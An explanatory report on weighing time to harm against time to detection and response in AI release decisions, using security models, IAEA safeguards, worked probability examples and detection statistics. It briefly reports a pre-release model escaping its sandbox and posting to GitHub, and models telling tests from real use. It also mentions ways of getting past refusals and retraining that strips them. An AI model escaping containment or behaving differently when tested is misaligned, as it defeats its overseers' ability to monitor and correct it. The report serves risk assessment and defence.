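# Time to Detection and Time to Harm in AI Release Decisions

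## What a release decision settles and why timing matters

Releasing an AI model means making a trained model available for other people to use, study, modify or build into products. Most of them mean no harm, but a few will try to use the model to break into computers, commit fraud or do worse, and the developer has to set the terms of release with them in mind. One way to decide is to compare three times. The time to harm runs from the start of an attempt at misuse to the damage it causes. The time to detection runs from the same start until someone able to act knows of the attempt, and the time to response runs from then until the misuse, or its damage, stops. If detection and response together take less time than the harm, somebody can step in before the damage occurs. This comparison has no established name, so this report calls it the "timing test".

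### The forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, rather than the two, open and closed, that people often argue about. They range from models that outsiders cannot use to models released with their training data and code. For questions of timing, it is enough to distinguish four forms of release, which differ in how far a developer can reverse the decision.

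| Form of release | Who can use the model | Who can watch its use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer |
| Staged access | Chosen users first, others later | The developer, while the model stays on its servers | The developer, on the same condition |
| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up | The developer | The developer, for one user or for everyone |
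| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once copies exist |

Companies usually use an AI system internally before releasing it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the most advanced future systems will also be used first inside the companies that build them. Outsiders see very little of this stage because most legal duties begin only when a system leaves the company, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. A model can still do harm while it is kept inside the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had paused a pre-release model after the model escaped its sandbox (a sealed test environment) and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

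Staged access lets in more users step by step. If the early users reach the model through the developer's own service and a problem turns up, the developer can update or retire every running instance with little disruption. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives this as the advantage of starting small. But developers have also staged the release of downloadable models, where the word "staged" can mislead. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying the risks between one size and the next. It could have stopped partway, but it could not have taken back a size it had already published. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the model itself, but Solaiman recounts that the model leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. A leak or theft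 turns any of the first three forms into the fourth.

With general hosted access, anyone may sign up, but the model stays on the developer's servers. Users send it requests through a chat window or an API, an interface that lets other software use the model. This is a form of what researchers call structured access, in which the developer offers a model's abilities through a channel it controls so that it can set rules, monitor use and revoke permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the term to Toby Shevlane. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when it finds a problem. It can block particular users, cap how much the model produces per hour, filter outputs, remove features, forbid certain uses or, as a last resort, shut the model down.

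Each of these has drawbacks, because customers come to depend on a hosted model, and a sudden shutdown could itself do harm if, say, an emergency service relied on it. Withdrawal also does not remove what the model has already produced, so a blocked user keeps any working malware or forged video they made with it.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who has them can run the model privately, change it and pass it on. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the open release of weights, after which a developer can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down.

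Microsoft tried to undo a model release in April 2024. Its researchers had published a language model called WizardLM 2 without a required test for toxic output, and they deleted it within hours. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it. Copies soon reappeared on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment*.

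Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judge that removing a model from hosting sites significantly hinders casual misusers, though motivated ones can still find a copy. Licence terms seem to offer less protection. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence expressly forbade. Releasing an improved version also gives no protection against someone who prefers to use the old one.

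Developers publish weights anyway, often for good reasons. Outside researchers can inspect the model, organizations can run it without sending sensitive data to a third party, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it. Security teams can run it on their own machines to look for flaws. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list all of these benefits in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, along with a wider spread of power over AI. They also note that the largest models take substantial computing power and skill to run and modify, so the added danger at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced actors.

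The same framework, which the safety organization Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, states the asymmetry that matters most for timing, which is that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back once they are public. Waiting preserves both options, but it denies the weights to everyone who would have used them in the meantime. The asymmetry is therefore a reason to be careful about the order of steps, but far from a sufficient reason never to publish.

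### Misuse, prevention and detection

Misuse here means a person deliberately using an AI model to cause harm. The model may simply be following instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates misuse from cases in which a system's own behavior departs from what people intended. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox looks like one of those cases. Making a model follow instructions more faithfully does nothing to prevent misuse and may make it easier.

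Five kinds of misuse make useful test cases because they differ widely in how fast they do damage and in who is likely to notice.

- **Hacking.** Attackers use models to find flaws in software and to write malicious code.
- **Biological weapons.** A model could give laboratory guidance to someone trying to make one. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.
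- **Fraud.** Criminals use generated content for scams and impersonation.
- **Influence campaigns.** Their organizers try to shift what large numbers of people believe, and in experiments AI-written content has changed beliefs as effectively as human writing.
- **Sexual imagery.** People use image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent.

Bengio and colleagues cover all five, and they warn that for most AI-related harms systematic data on frequency and severity remains limited.

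A developer can try to prevent misuse or to catch it in progress. Prevention includes leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and filtering its inputs and outputs. Detection includes software that flags suspicious accounts, staff who review the flagged conversations, and reports from outsiders. Filtering can also count as detection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classifies it that way in its series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, since a filter has to recognize a bad request to block it.

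For questions of timing, it makes more sense to sort safeguards by their result. A filter that blocks the answer ends that attempt immediately, so the time to detection doesn't matter in that case. If the same software lets the answer through and flags the account for review, the attempt continues, and the reviewer has to intervene before it causes harm.

Prevention is imperfect because users can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps. It is weaker still for open-weight models, because filters outside the model don't carry over to private copies. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that retraining on harmful examples, sometimes just dozens, can undo a model's trained refusals. Cleaning the training data holds up better. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defenses developers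 add afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

Detection has a different weakness because it stops nothing by itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that the value of monitoring depends on whether a warning reliably triggers a timely intervention, such as human review or restricted access. A developer that logs every conversation but reads the logs a month later will be too late to stop most frauds.

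However, people other than the developer can also notice a problem. A bank may spot a strange transfer, a hospital a strange infection, or a security team an intruder on its network, without knowing that an AI model was involved. The timing test therefore applies to open weights as well, because publishing a model's weights prevents the developer from seeing how it is used but doesn't prevent others from noticing the effects.

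### The timing test and the cost of a mistake

A kitchen fire shows how the test works. A pan of oil catches fire while the cook is in the next room. The smoke alarm sounds after one minute, and the cook needs another minute to reach the pan and cover it. If the flames take five minutes to reach the curtains, the cook loses only the pan. If they take ninety seconds, the kitchen burns even though the alarm worked. A smoke alarm can't help against a gas explosion, which has to be prevented by keeping the pipes sound. Safety therefore depends not just on the quality of the alarm but on whether someone can notice and act before a particular danger does its damage. The same kitchen can be safe from one danger and unprotected from another, and the same is true of the public when an AI model poses several dangers.

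Whether detection comes before harm matters to a release decision because it determines whether the developer can correct a mistake in time. Suppose a company hosts a model that turns out to help criminals more than its tests had suggested. If somebody catches the misuse before it does damage, the company can block the users, tighten the filters or pull the model, and the mistake does little harm. If the damage comes first, these measures can only prevent further harm.

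O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this sort. A company raises the hourly limit on requests to its model, and users discover that they can now run software agents on it for long stretches. Journalists then reveal that a political opposition has been using such agents to destabilize the government of a small country. The company restores the old limit, as its emergency plan provides, and the follow-up, which includes identifying the culprits, takes several months. The company could have reversed its decision at any time, but it learned of the campaign from the press, too late to prevent it.

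A release is correctable only if the developer can withdraw or restrict the model and somebody notices misuse early enough for that to help. Open weights cannot be withdrawn or restricted, no matter how quickly misuse is detected or how slowly harm follows. Other people may still catch each attempt in time, as when a bank halts fraudulent transfers, but the bank has to keep doing so for as long as copies of the model circulate.

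When a release cannot be corrected later, the decision has to be right at the start, which is a demanding standard given the state of testing. Zhang, who makes this point about open weights, quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe." Bengio and colleagues likewise report that test results from before release do not reliably predict what happens in use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected until after release.

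The rule that irreversible decisions must be right the first time still permits some open-weight releases, even though no test can establish safety. Where a model adds little to what a criminal could already do, misjudging it would do little harm, and Bengio and colleagues allow that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous. The more damage a mistake would allow, the more certain a developer must be before release. Some developers have held models back for this reason, as Anthropic did when it kept its Mythos model from the public over hacking concerns.

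The test covers one route to harm at a time, such as a phone call in which a cloned voice asks an accounts clerk for an urgent payment. Someone who has learned the method should be able to estimate how long each step takes, judge whether the damage or the response would come first, and use that answer to choose between internal use, staged access, hosting and open weights.

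## The timing test and its arithmetic

Banks rate a vault by how long it would hold out against a cutting torch. The computer-security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed judging computer networks in the same way. His condition for a secure system is

P > D + R

In the inequality P > D + R, P is the protection time, or how long a barrier delays an attacker, D is the time the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is the time the defender then takes to react. The timing test replaces P with the time to harm, which includes the attacker's own work as well as any delay a barrier causes. A fraudster using an AI model may meet no barrier and still need three weeks to find a victim, win their trust and arrange a payment.

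### The jewellery store

Schwartau explains the formula with a robbery. A thief smashes the window of a jewellery store with a hammer. The glass delays nobody, so P is zero. Sensors pick up the break-in within about one second, and Schwartau puts the reaction time at 120 seconds, which is how long the robbers allow themselves. Since no D and R can add up to less than zero, the store fails the test, and he turns to a different quantity, the exposure time:

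E = D + R

For the store, this comes to 121 seconds. The owner can ask how much a thief could take in two minutes, and an insurer can price that potential loss.

The figure of 121 seconds is a best case. Schwartau allows 20 seconds for the alarm to call the police, 20 for the police to check the call, 20 to reach a patrol car and one to four minutes for the drive. Those steps take two to five minutes in total, so with a four-minute drive the exposure would be 301 seconds, about two and a half times his figure.

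His second example is a computer network whose intrusion detector detects an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying the staff takes two minutes, getting someone in position to act takes five, and the repair takes two. The network is exposed for 9 minutes and 10 seconds in total, and detection accounts for less than 2% of that, so a faster detector would hardly help. Schwartau adds that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday. He calls reaction the overlooked part of security and advises companies to decide in advance what an administrator may do in response to each alarm before calling management.

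Early detection does little good without a response, as a hijacking in February 2014 shows. The co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome took over the plane and told ground control that he had done so. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without an escort because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017, *When to Invest in Security*).

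Schwartau sets P at zero for computer networks too, because nobody can measure how long their defences would last. The same caution makes sense for a model's refusals. The time to harm can still be long if the attacker has a lot of work left to do, and the developer should estimate that work directly.

### How often the defender looks

Farhang and Grossklags turned Schwartau's idea into a mathematical game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer system. The attacker strikes and the defender checks the system, each at regular intervals, but neither knows exactly when the other will move. Every move uses resources, and each player wants to hold the system for as much of the time as possible while using as few resources as possible.

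Under the game's rules, the defender cannot detect an attack in progress. A check detects the attacker only if it begins after the attacker has taken over the system, and the defender regains control after the reaction time. The defender therefore never stops an individual attack before it succeeds, and the game is about how long the attacker keeps the system.

Let A be the time between attacks and C the time between checks. If the defender checks often enough to recover before the next attack, the share of time the defender holds the system is

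1 − (C/2 + D + R) / A

Protection time does not appear in this formula. If the checks are further apart than A + P + D + R, the share is instead

(A/2 + P) / C

and now detection and reaction times have dropped out. Suppose an attack comes every 30 days and takes two days to succeed, while detection and recovery take one day each. A defender who checks every 10 days holds the system 77% of the time. One who checks every 60 days holds it 28% of the time, and even instant detection and recovery would not raise that figure. Farhang and Grossklags conclude that a defender who checks regularly should invest in faster detection and reaction, and one who seldom checks should invest only in stronger protection.

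The term C/2 in the first formula is the average wait for the next check, and it applies outside this game too. If a developer has staff check flagged accounts once a month, the wait adds about 15 days to the average time to detection, however quickly the software flags them.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have planned around a timing test for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to make weapons. It starts from the "conversion time", the time a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. The 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* states that detection time should roughly match conversion time, and it sets a goal for each kind of material.

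| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel, which has been in a reactor | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

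The IAEA bases its conversion times on the pessimistic assumption that the country already has the facilities it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. Someone applying the timing test to an AI model can likewise measure the time to harm for a misuser who has already prepared everything that does not require the model.

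The glossary's current edition, IAEA (2022), keeps the conversion times but changes the definition of detection time. In 2001, detection time was the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. It is now an estimate of the time available for detecting a step toward a weapon, so it depends on the adversary's schedule, and inspectors have to work within it.

In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the goals fail by their own standard. He pointed out that the goal for weapon-usable metal is one month, but a country would need only 7 to 10 days to convert the metal into weapon parts, so inspectors could meet the goal and still find the parts already finished.

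His other objection was that even a month is far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a country from building a weapon. That is not enough time for the IAEA's staff to write a report for its governing board, let alone for the board to take the matter to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's goals cover only the time to detection, but the timing test also counts the time to response, which would be much longer in this case. Cochran concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not hold such material at all.

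A late discovery can still be useful because the IAEA also aims to deter, and a government that expects to be discovered may never start. The 2022 glossary describes deterrence as hard to quantify but stronger when the agency is better at detecting. This argument is weaker for AI misuse because a criminal with a false name and a rented server can often hide their identity and move out of reach of sanctions, which a government cannot do.

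A detection goal also means little if inspectors cannot get in. Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reports that the IAEA had been unable to reach Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for five months, although under its guidelines it should verify the stock every month. A year later, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA did not know the exact location of one enrichment plant or whether it held nuclear material. If a model leaks, its developer loses the ability to monitor its use just as abruptly, and any estimate of detection time that relied on that monitoring becomes worthless.

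Governments can also abandon an inconvenient timing standard. American law includes a "timely warning" standard that bears on whether the United States may let other countries reprocess spent nuclear fuel, a process that separates out the plutonium. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, describes a systematic dismantling of the standard from 1978 to 1996.

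### When the times vary

Schwartau's inequality and the IAEA's goals compare one number with another, but real attacks vary widely. Farhang and Grossklags looked at 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database that ran to 2016. Only 150 had an exact time to discovery, ranging from 10 hours to six years, with an average of 198 days. The database had exact figures for both the theft of data and its discovery for just four incidents, and in all four the thieves had taken the data before anyone noticed.

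Farhang and Grossklags treat each time in their game as a constant and leave chance for later work. The simplest way to add chance comes from elementary probability and is not their result. Suppose that the time to harm and the combined time for detection and response each follow an exponential distribution, with averages h and d. Each event is then as likely to happen today as on any other day, if it has not happened yet. Short times are common, and very long ones are rare but possible.

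Take an h of 30 days and a d of 10 days. On any day when the attempt is still under way, the chance that the harm occurs is about 1 in 30, and the chance that somebody stops the attempt is about 1 in 10. Stopping it is three times as likely as harm, and this stays true every day until one of them happens. Defenders therefore stop three attempts out of four. In general, the probability that detection and response come first is

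(1/d) / (1/d + 1/h) = h / (h + d)

If harm takes 30 days on average and detection and response take 10, defenders stop 75% of attempts by this calculation. If every attempt took exactly 30 days and every response exactly 10, defenders would stop them all with 20 days to spare. For only one attempt in a hundred to succeed, the average time to harm would have to be 99 times the average time for detection and response.

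How much varying times matter depends on which of them varies.

| Time to harm | Detection plus response | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Always 30 days | Always 10 days | None |
| Always 30 days | Varies, 10 days on average | 5% |
| Varies, 30 days on average | Always 10 days | 28% |
| Varies, 30 days on average | Varies, 10 days on average | 25% |

Most of the damage occurs because the time to harm varies and some attackers finish in less than 10 days. A developer therefore needs to know what share of attempts are this fast, because an estimate based on the average attempt will miss them.

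The formula also assumes that an attacker's speed is unrelated to how hard they are to catch, but skilled attackers are likely to be both faster and better hidden. Suppose half of all attempts come from amateurs, who need an average of 50 days to succeed, and half from professionals, who need 10. Defenders stop amateurs after an average of 2 days and professionals after 18. The overall averages are still 30 days to succeed and 10 days to be stopped, but now 34% of attempts succeed, and professionals make most of the successful ones.

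Defenders never notice some attempts. The 2001 glossary gives 90% as the IAEA's figure for a "high" probability of detection. If defenders miss one attempt in ten and the times are otherwise as before, about a third of attempts succeed instead of a quarter. Splitting the 10 days into two stages, with an average of 5 days for detection and 5 for response, has a smaller effect, raising the share that succeed from a quarter to 27%.

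The exponential distribution fits the incident data only roughly. With an average of 198 days, it predicts that victims discover 10% of attacks within 20 days and 63% within 198 days. The real figures were 23% and 72%. Quick discoveries were more common than predicted, and a few very slow ones raised the average. The expression h / (h + d) is therefore only a first estimate, and finding reliable values for h and d is harder than calculating it. It is useful mainly for showing that many attempts can still get through when detection is, on average, much faster than harm.

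### Three shapes of harm

How much a defender gains by acting sooner depends on how the damage builds up. For a single attempt, let H be the time when the damage occurs or begins, and T the time when somebody stops the attempt. If T comes before H, there is no loss. If T comes later, the loss takes one of three forms.

| Shape of harm | Example | Loss when T is later than H |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | An irreversible payment to a fraudster | L, the full amount |
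| Steady loss | A thief drawing money from an account every day | c × (T − H), where c is the loss per day |
| Exponential growth | A computer worm that copies itself from machine to machine | a × 2^((T − H)/k), where a is the initial damage and k the doubling time |

When the harm is a single event, a response that arrives a day late prevents no more of it than one that arrives a year late, though it may help catch the culprit. With the earlier averages h and d, the expected loss per attempt is L × d / (h + d). If the payment L is $40,000, h is 30 days and d is 10 days, the expected loss is $10,000.

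When losses accrue steadily, even a late response saves whatever the thief has not yet taken. In Schwartau's jewellery store example, the thieves fill their bags until the police arrive. With exponentially distributed times, a quarter of attempts reach the point where the thief starts taking money. From then on, the response takes another 10 days on average, however long the attempt has already lasted. The expected loss per attempt is therefore c × d² / (h + d), or $2,500 if the thief takes $1,000 a day.

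The squared term makes speed more valuable because faster defenders prevent more thefts and also cut short the ones they fail to prevent. If defenders halve d to 5 days, the expected loss falls by 43% for the single payment and by 71% for the daily withdrawals.

Acting early helps most when harm grows exponentially. A computer worm that starts on one machine and doubles every day reaches 1,024 machines after 10 days. Stopping it after 5 days limits it to 32 machines, while stopping it after 11 days lets it reach 2,048. An infectious disease spreads the same way until it begins to run out of people to infect.

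Average response times are especially misleading for harms that grow. If a slower worm doubles every 8 days and defenders always stop it after 10 days, it ends at about 2.4 times its starting size. If response times instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, the worm's average final size is about 7.5 times its starting size, because the occasional slow response gives it much longer to grow. With a doubling time below about 7 days, the calculated average size becomes infinite. A real worm would run out of machines to infect, but nearly all the expected damage would still come from the slowest responses. A team that usually reacts within hours but occasionally takes a month should worry most about the month-long responses.

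### From one attempt to a whole release

Stopping one fraudster does not correct a release. For that, the developer has to notice that many people are misusing the model in the same way and then restrict or withdraw it. This process has its own time to detection and its own time to response, both usually longer than those for a single attempt, and harm continues in the meantime. If attempts succeed at a rate of r per day, then

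harms before correction ≈ r × (time to detection + time to response)

Suppose criminals start eight frauds a day with a hosted model and a quarter of them succeed, so r is 2 a day. The developer needs 20 days to see the pattern and 10 more to fix it. About 60 frauds will succeed before the fix, and at $5,000 each they will cost the victims $300,000. The developer could halve that number by correcting the release in 15 days instead of 30. Banks could achieve almost as much by acting faster on individual cases. If they cut their average detection and response time from 10 days to 5, r falls to 1.14 a day and the number of successful frauds falls to 34.

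Only frauds that would not have happened without the model should count towards r. The rate may also rise as criminals learn the method from one another, in which case 60 is too low. With open weights, the harms continue until other defenders bring the rate down, and at 2 a day there would be 730 in the first year.

Societies often bear losses like these. They can weigh the $300,000 against the benefits of the release, and someone can compensate the victims. People also learn of the problem from the early frauds. At 2 successful frauds a day, the chance of a week with none is less than one in a million, so such a week would be strong evidence that the estimate was too high.

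There is no such evidence before a catastrophe. Suppose a model adds a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills a very large number of people. The first year would pass without an attack 99 times out of 100. If the true figure were 10%, it would still do so 90 times out of 100. The developer therefore learns almost nothing from a year without an attack about which figure is right. With nothing to prompt a correction, the model stays available, and over ten years a 1% annual chance adds up to almost 10%.

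If the developer learns of the problem only from the first harm, the total becomes

1 + r × (time to detection + time to response)

with both times now running from that first harm. In the fraud example the total is 61, and the extra 1 hardly matters. For an attack that would come once a century, a correction within 30 days leaves a total of 1.0008. The correction has prevented practically every later attack, but the first one was the catastrophe.

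Failed attempts might give warning before one succeeds. With an h of 30 days and a d of 10, defenders will stop an average of three attempts before one succeeds, and each of those could prompt the developer to restrict the model. But the first attempt has a one in four chance of succeeding, and if nobody changes anything, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 76%. To reduce the risk from a single attempt to one in a thousand, with harm still taking 30 days on average, defenders would have to detect and stop it within an average of 43 minutes. Few institutions could promise that for a plot they do not yet know exists. Cochran faced the same difficulty with weapon-usable metal and proposed keeping the material out of reach instead of asking inspectors to work faster.

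## Measuring the two times without fooling yourself

The timing test requires a time to harm and a combined time for detection and response. Nobody can look these up for an unreleased model, so an analyst has to break each one into steps small enough to estimate, then combine the estimates. People who protect nuclear sites already work this way. They list the steps on an intruder's path, estimate how long each takes, and compare the time the intruder still needs with the time the guards need to respond.

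### Mapping one route to harm

For misuse of an AI model, the procedure has four parts.

1. List everything the attacker has to do, in order, with the time each step takes someone well prepared.
2. Mark the steps where the model helps, and estimate how the attacker would manage without it.
3. Mark the last moment at which stopping the attacker still prevents the damage.
4. For each step, write down who could notice, how likely they are to understand what they have noticed, and how long they would then need to stop the attacker.

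In this invented example, a con man wants to sell a worthless old painting as the work of a minor master. In step 2, he uses a hosted model to draft letters that give the painting a distinguished history. The table's layout comes from *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a set of workshop slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

| Step | Days | Days left afterwards | Who could notice | Chance | Days needed to respond |
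|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. He finds and buys an unsigned painting | 20 | 55 | Nobody | – | – |
| 2. He has the model draft the letters | 4 | 51 | The developer | 10% | 40 |
| 3. He copies the letters onto old paper | 6 | 45 | Nobody | – | – |
| 4. An auction house's expert examines everything | 10 | 35 | The expert | 30% | 1 |
| 5. The auction house publishes its catalogue and holds the sale | 21 | 14 | Curators at a public museum | 20% | 10 |
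| 6. The buyer pays and sends the painting to a restorer | 7 | 7 | The restorer | 50% | 10 |
| 7. The auction house holds the money, then pays the con man | 7 | 0 | Nobody | – | – |

The time to harm is 75 days. The auction house can cancel the sale and refund the buyer until the payout on day 75, but somebody has to notice the fraud well before then. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a text for people who guard nuclear sites, defines a "critical detection point" as the last point of detection at which the response takes less time than the attacker still needs. In this case that point is the catalogue, when the curators have 14 days left and need 10 to respond. The restorer is the most likely to spot the fraud, but has only 7 days left and needs 10 to convince everyone.

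If the chances are independent, all three useful observers miss the fraud in 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, of attempts, and the con man gets his money. Counting the restorer too would raise the share of frauds that someone notices before the payout to 75%. That figure would be true, but it would badly overstate the protection, because the con man would still get his money about half the time.

Delay helps the defender only after someone has noticed the attempt. Holding the money for four more days would make the restorer's warning useful and stop 75% of attempts. If the hunt for a painting took four days longer instead, no attempts would be stopped, because nobody is watching yet at that stage.

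The developer needs 40 days because closing the con man's account would achieve little, since he already has the letters. The developer has to persuade the police to act, and the police have to find the right auction house. With open weights, the developer would see nothing, and the share of frauds stopped in time would fall from 50% to 44%, so hosting protects about six buyers in a hundred on this route.

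Finding out whether the model makes matters worse takes a separate calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends estimating the risk with little or no use of AI before estimating what AI adds. Suppose that without the model the letters take 30 days instead of 4 and are clumsier, so the expert spots 60% of them. The fraud then takes 101 days and succeeds 32% of the time. The model raises the success rate to 50%, but the 26 days it saves add nothing to that increase because they all fall before anyone could notice.

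The saved days still matter because the con man can try again sooner. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats the frequency of attacks and their chance of success as separate factors, alongside the number of attackers and the harm each success does. If he worked without a break, the con man could make 3.6 attempts a year without the model and 4.9 with it. His successes would roughly double, from 1.2 a year to 2.5.

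A developer can measure some of these numbers. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose paying testers to get a set of harmful requests past a model's safeguards and recording how long they take. Because account bans would keep interrupting the testers, the developer tells them when it would have banned them instead of doing so, and adds the time a separate team needed to get around a ban. Estimates for the other steps usually rely on expert judgment. According to the ORNL slides, calculated results can imply more accuracy than the data support, and ratings from "very low" to "very high" are an alternative. If the chances in the table are guesses, 49.6% is too precise and "about half" is a fair summary.

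### Where the clock starts

The con man begins looking for a painting 20 days before he first uses the model. If we count from the start of his search, the harm takes 75 days and the developer needs 64, including 24 before it notices. If we count from his first request to the model, both times are 20 days shorter, at 55 and 44 days, so the margin is still 11 days.

Comparing the two times is misleading when they start from different events. A developer naturally counts from the first request, where its logs begin, while police and victims describe the whole fraud. Subtracting the developer's 44 days to detection from the police's 75 days to harm gives a margin of 31 days, but 20 of those days came before the first request, so the real margin is 11 days.

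Attackers may also start using the model late in their plan. Suppose an accomplice drafts the letters in the same four days, and the con man uses the model only to answer the expert's questions in step 4. The developer then cannot notice until about day 40. That leaves 35 days for a response that takes 40, so the developer can no longer stop the fraud, even though it takes as long as before. For a release decision, it is usually better to measure from the first harmful request, because that gives the time the developer has to respond.

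A study's definitions can rule out short times to harm before anything is measured. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. That makes sense for the large-scale harms they consider, but it means no attempt in such an analysis can be quick. Their treatment of the developer's response is more widely useful. They assume that a developer needs a month to correct a release, which is an arbitrary placeholder, and therefore require the developer to keep the risk forecast for a month ahead, rather than today's risk, below its limit.

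### What the records leave out

Records of real attacks omit some cases, and those cases are rarely typical, so the records can mislead even though they seem safer than expert guesses. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that many misuses of AI go undetected. If these differ from the detected ones, any analysis of the records is biased, and collecting more records of the same kind won't necessarily fix this. If a developer catches 60 attempts in an average of five days and never learns of another 40, its records will show an average detection time of five days.

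Recent cases cause a less obvious error. Suppose attempts begin at a steady rate from the day a model is released, and detection times follow the exponential distribution used earlier, with a mean of 60 days. If, 60 days after release, the developer averages the detection times of the cases it has found, it will get about 17 days. This average is too low because the developer has found only 37% of the attempts begun so far, mostly those that were detected quickly.

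Epidemiologists call this right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from early 2020, when correcting for it raised the estimated average incubation period of COVID-19 from 3.49 days to 4.69. The bias is worst while cases are multiplying, because more of them are recent, and misuse of a new model may well grow this way. Charniga and colleagues advise grouping cases by when they started and correcting for those not yet visible. A developer can also plant its own test attempts, because it knows when each one began and can count the ones its staff never caught.

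Figures for how fast attackers exploit software flaws have the opposite gap, because they leave out flaws that nobody exploited. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites Householder and colleagues' study of 75,807 flaws, of which 3,164 had public attack code. The median time until the code appeared was 2 days, but this covers only the 4% of flaws with public attack code.

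Leaving out undetected cases makes defenders look faster than they are, and leaving out unexploited flaws does the same for attackers. Leaving out recent slow cases makes both look faster, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

In the same study the mean was 91 days, because attack code for a few flaws took a very long time to appear. Someone who used the mean as the time to harm would expect to have three months to prepare, but half of the attack code appeared within two days. For detection times the median is the riskier figure, because it can be short even when a few cases are very slow.

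Recorded dates may not mark the events they seem to. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced the first evidence of exploitation for 3,756 flaws and found that 2,401 of the dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw. In an earlier run, one data collector had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack, a mistake that accounted for 40% of the dates. Fixing it reduced the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. They could find the mistake because they had kept the source of every date.

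### The price of a faster alarm

A developer can always detect misuse sooner by acting on weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. Statisticians study this tradeoff as "quickest change detection". Data arrive every day, their pattern changes at some unknown moment, and the goal is to detect the change quickly without raising too many false alarms before it happens.

The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page devised. Each day the detector calculates how probable the day's data would be under misuse and under normal use, divides the first probability by the second, and takes the logarithm as a score. It adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The reset prevents months of innocent activity from counting in a user's favour once misuse begins.

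Gary Lorden, whose work Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, survey, showed in 1971 how fast any such detector can be when false alarms are very rare. CUSUM reaches his limit, which is roughly

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / information per observation

The information is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. As *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound, each observation supplies some evidence on average, and the detector has to collect ln(mean time between false alarms) nats before it can raise an alarm. At 0.1 nats a day, a typical day's data are about 10% more probable under misuse than under normal use, and these daily ratios multiply. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days, the detector needs ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, which take 69 days to collect.

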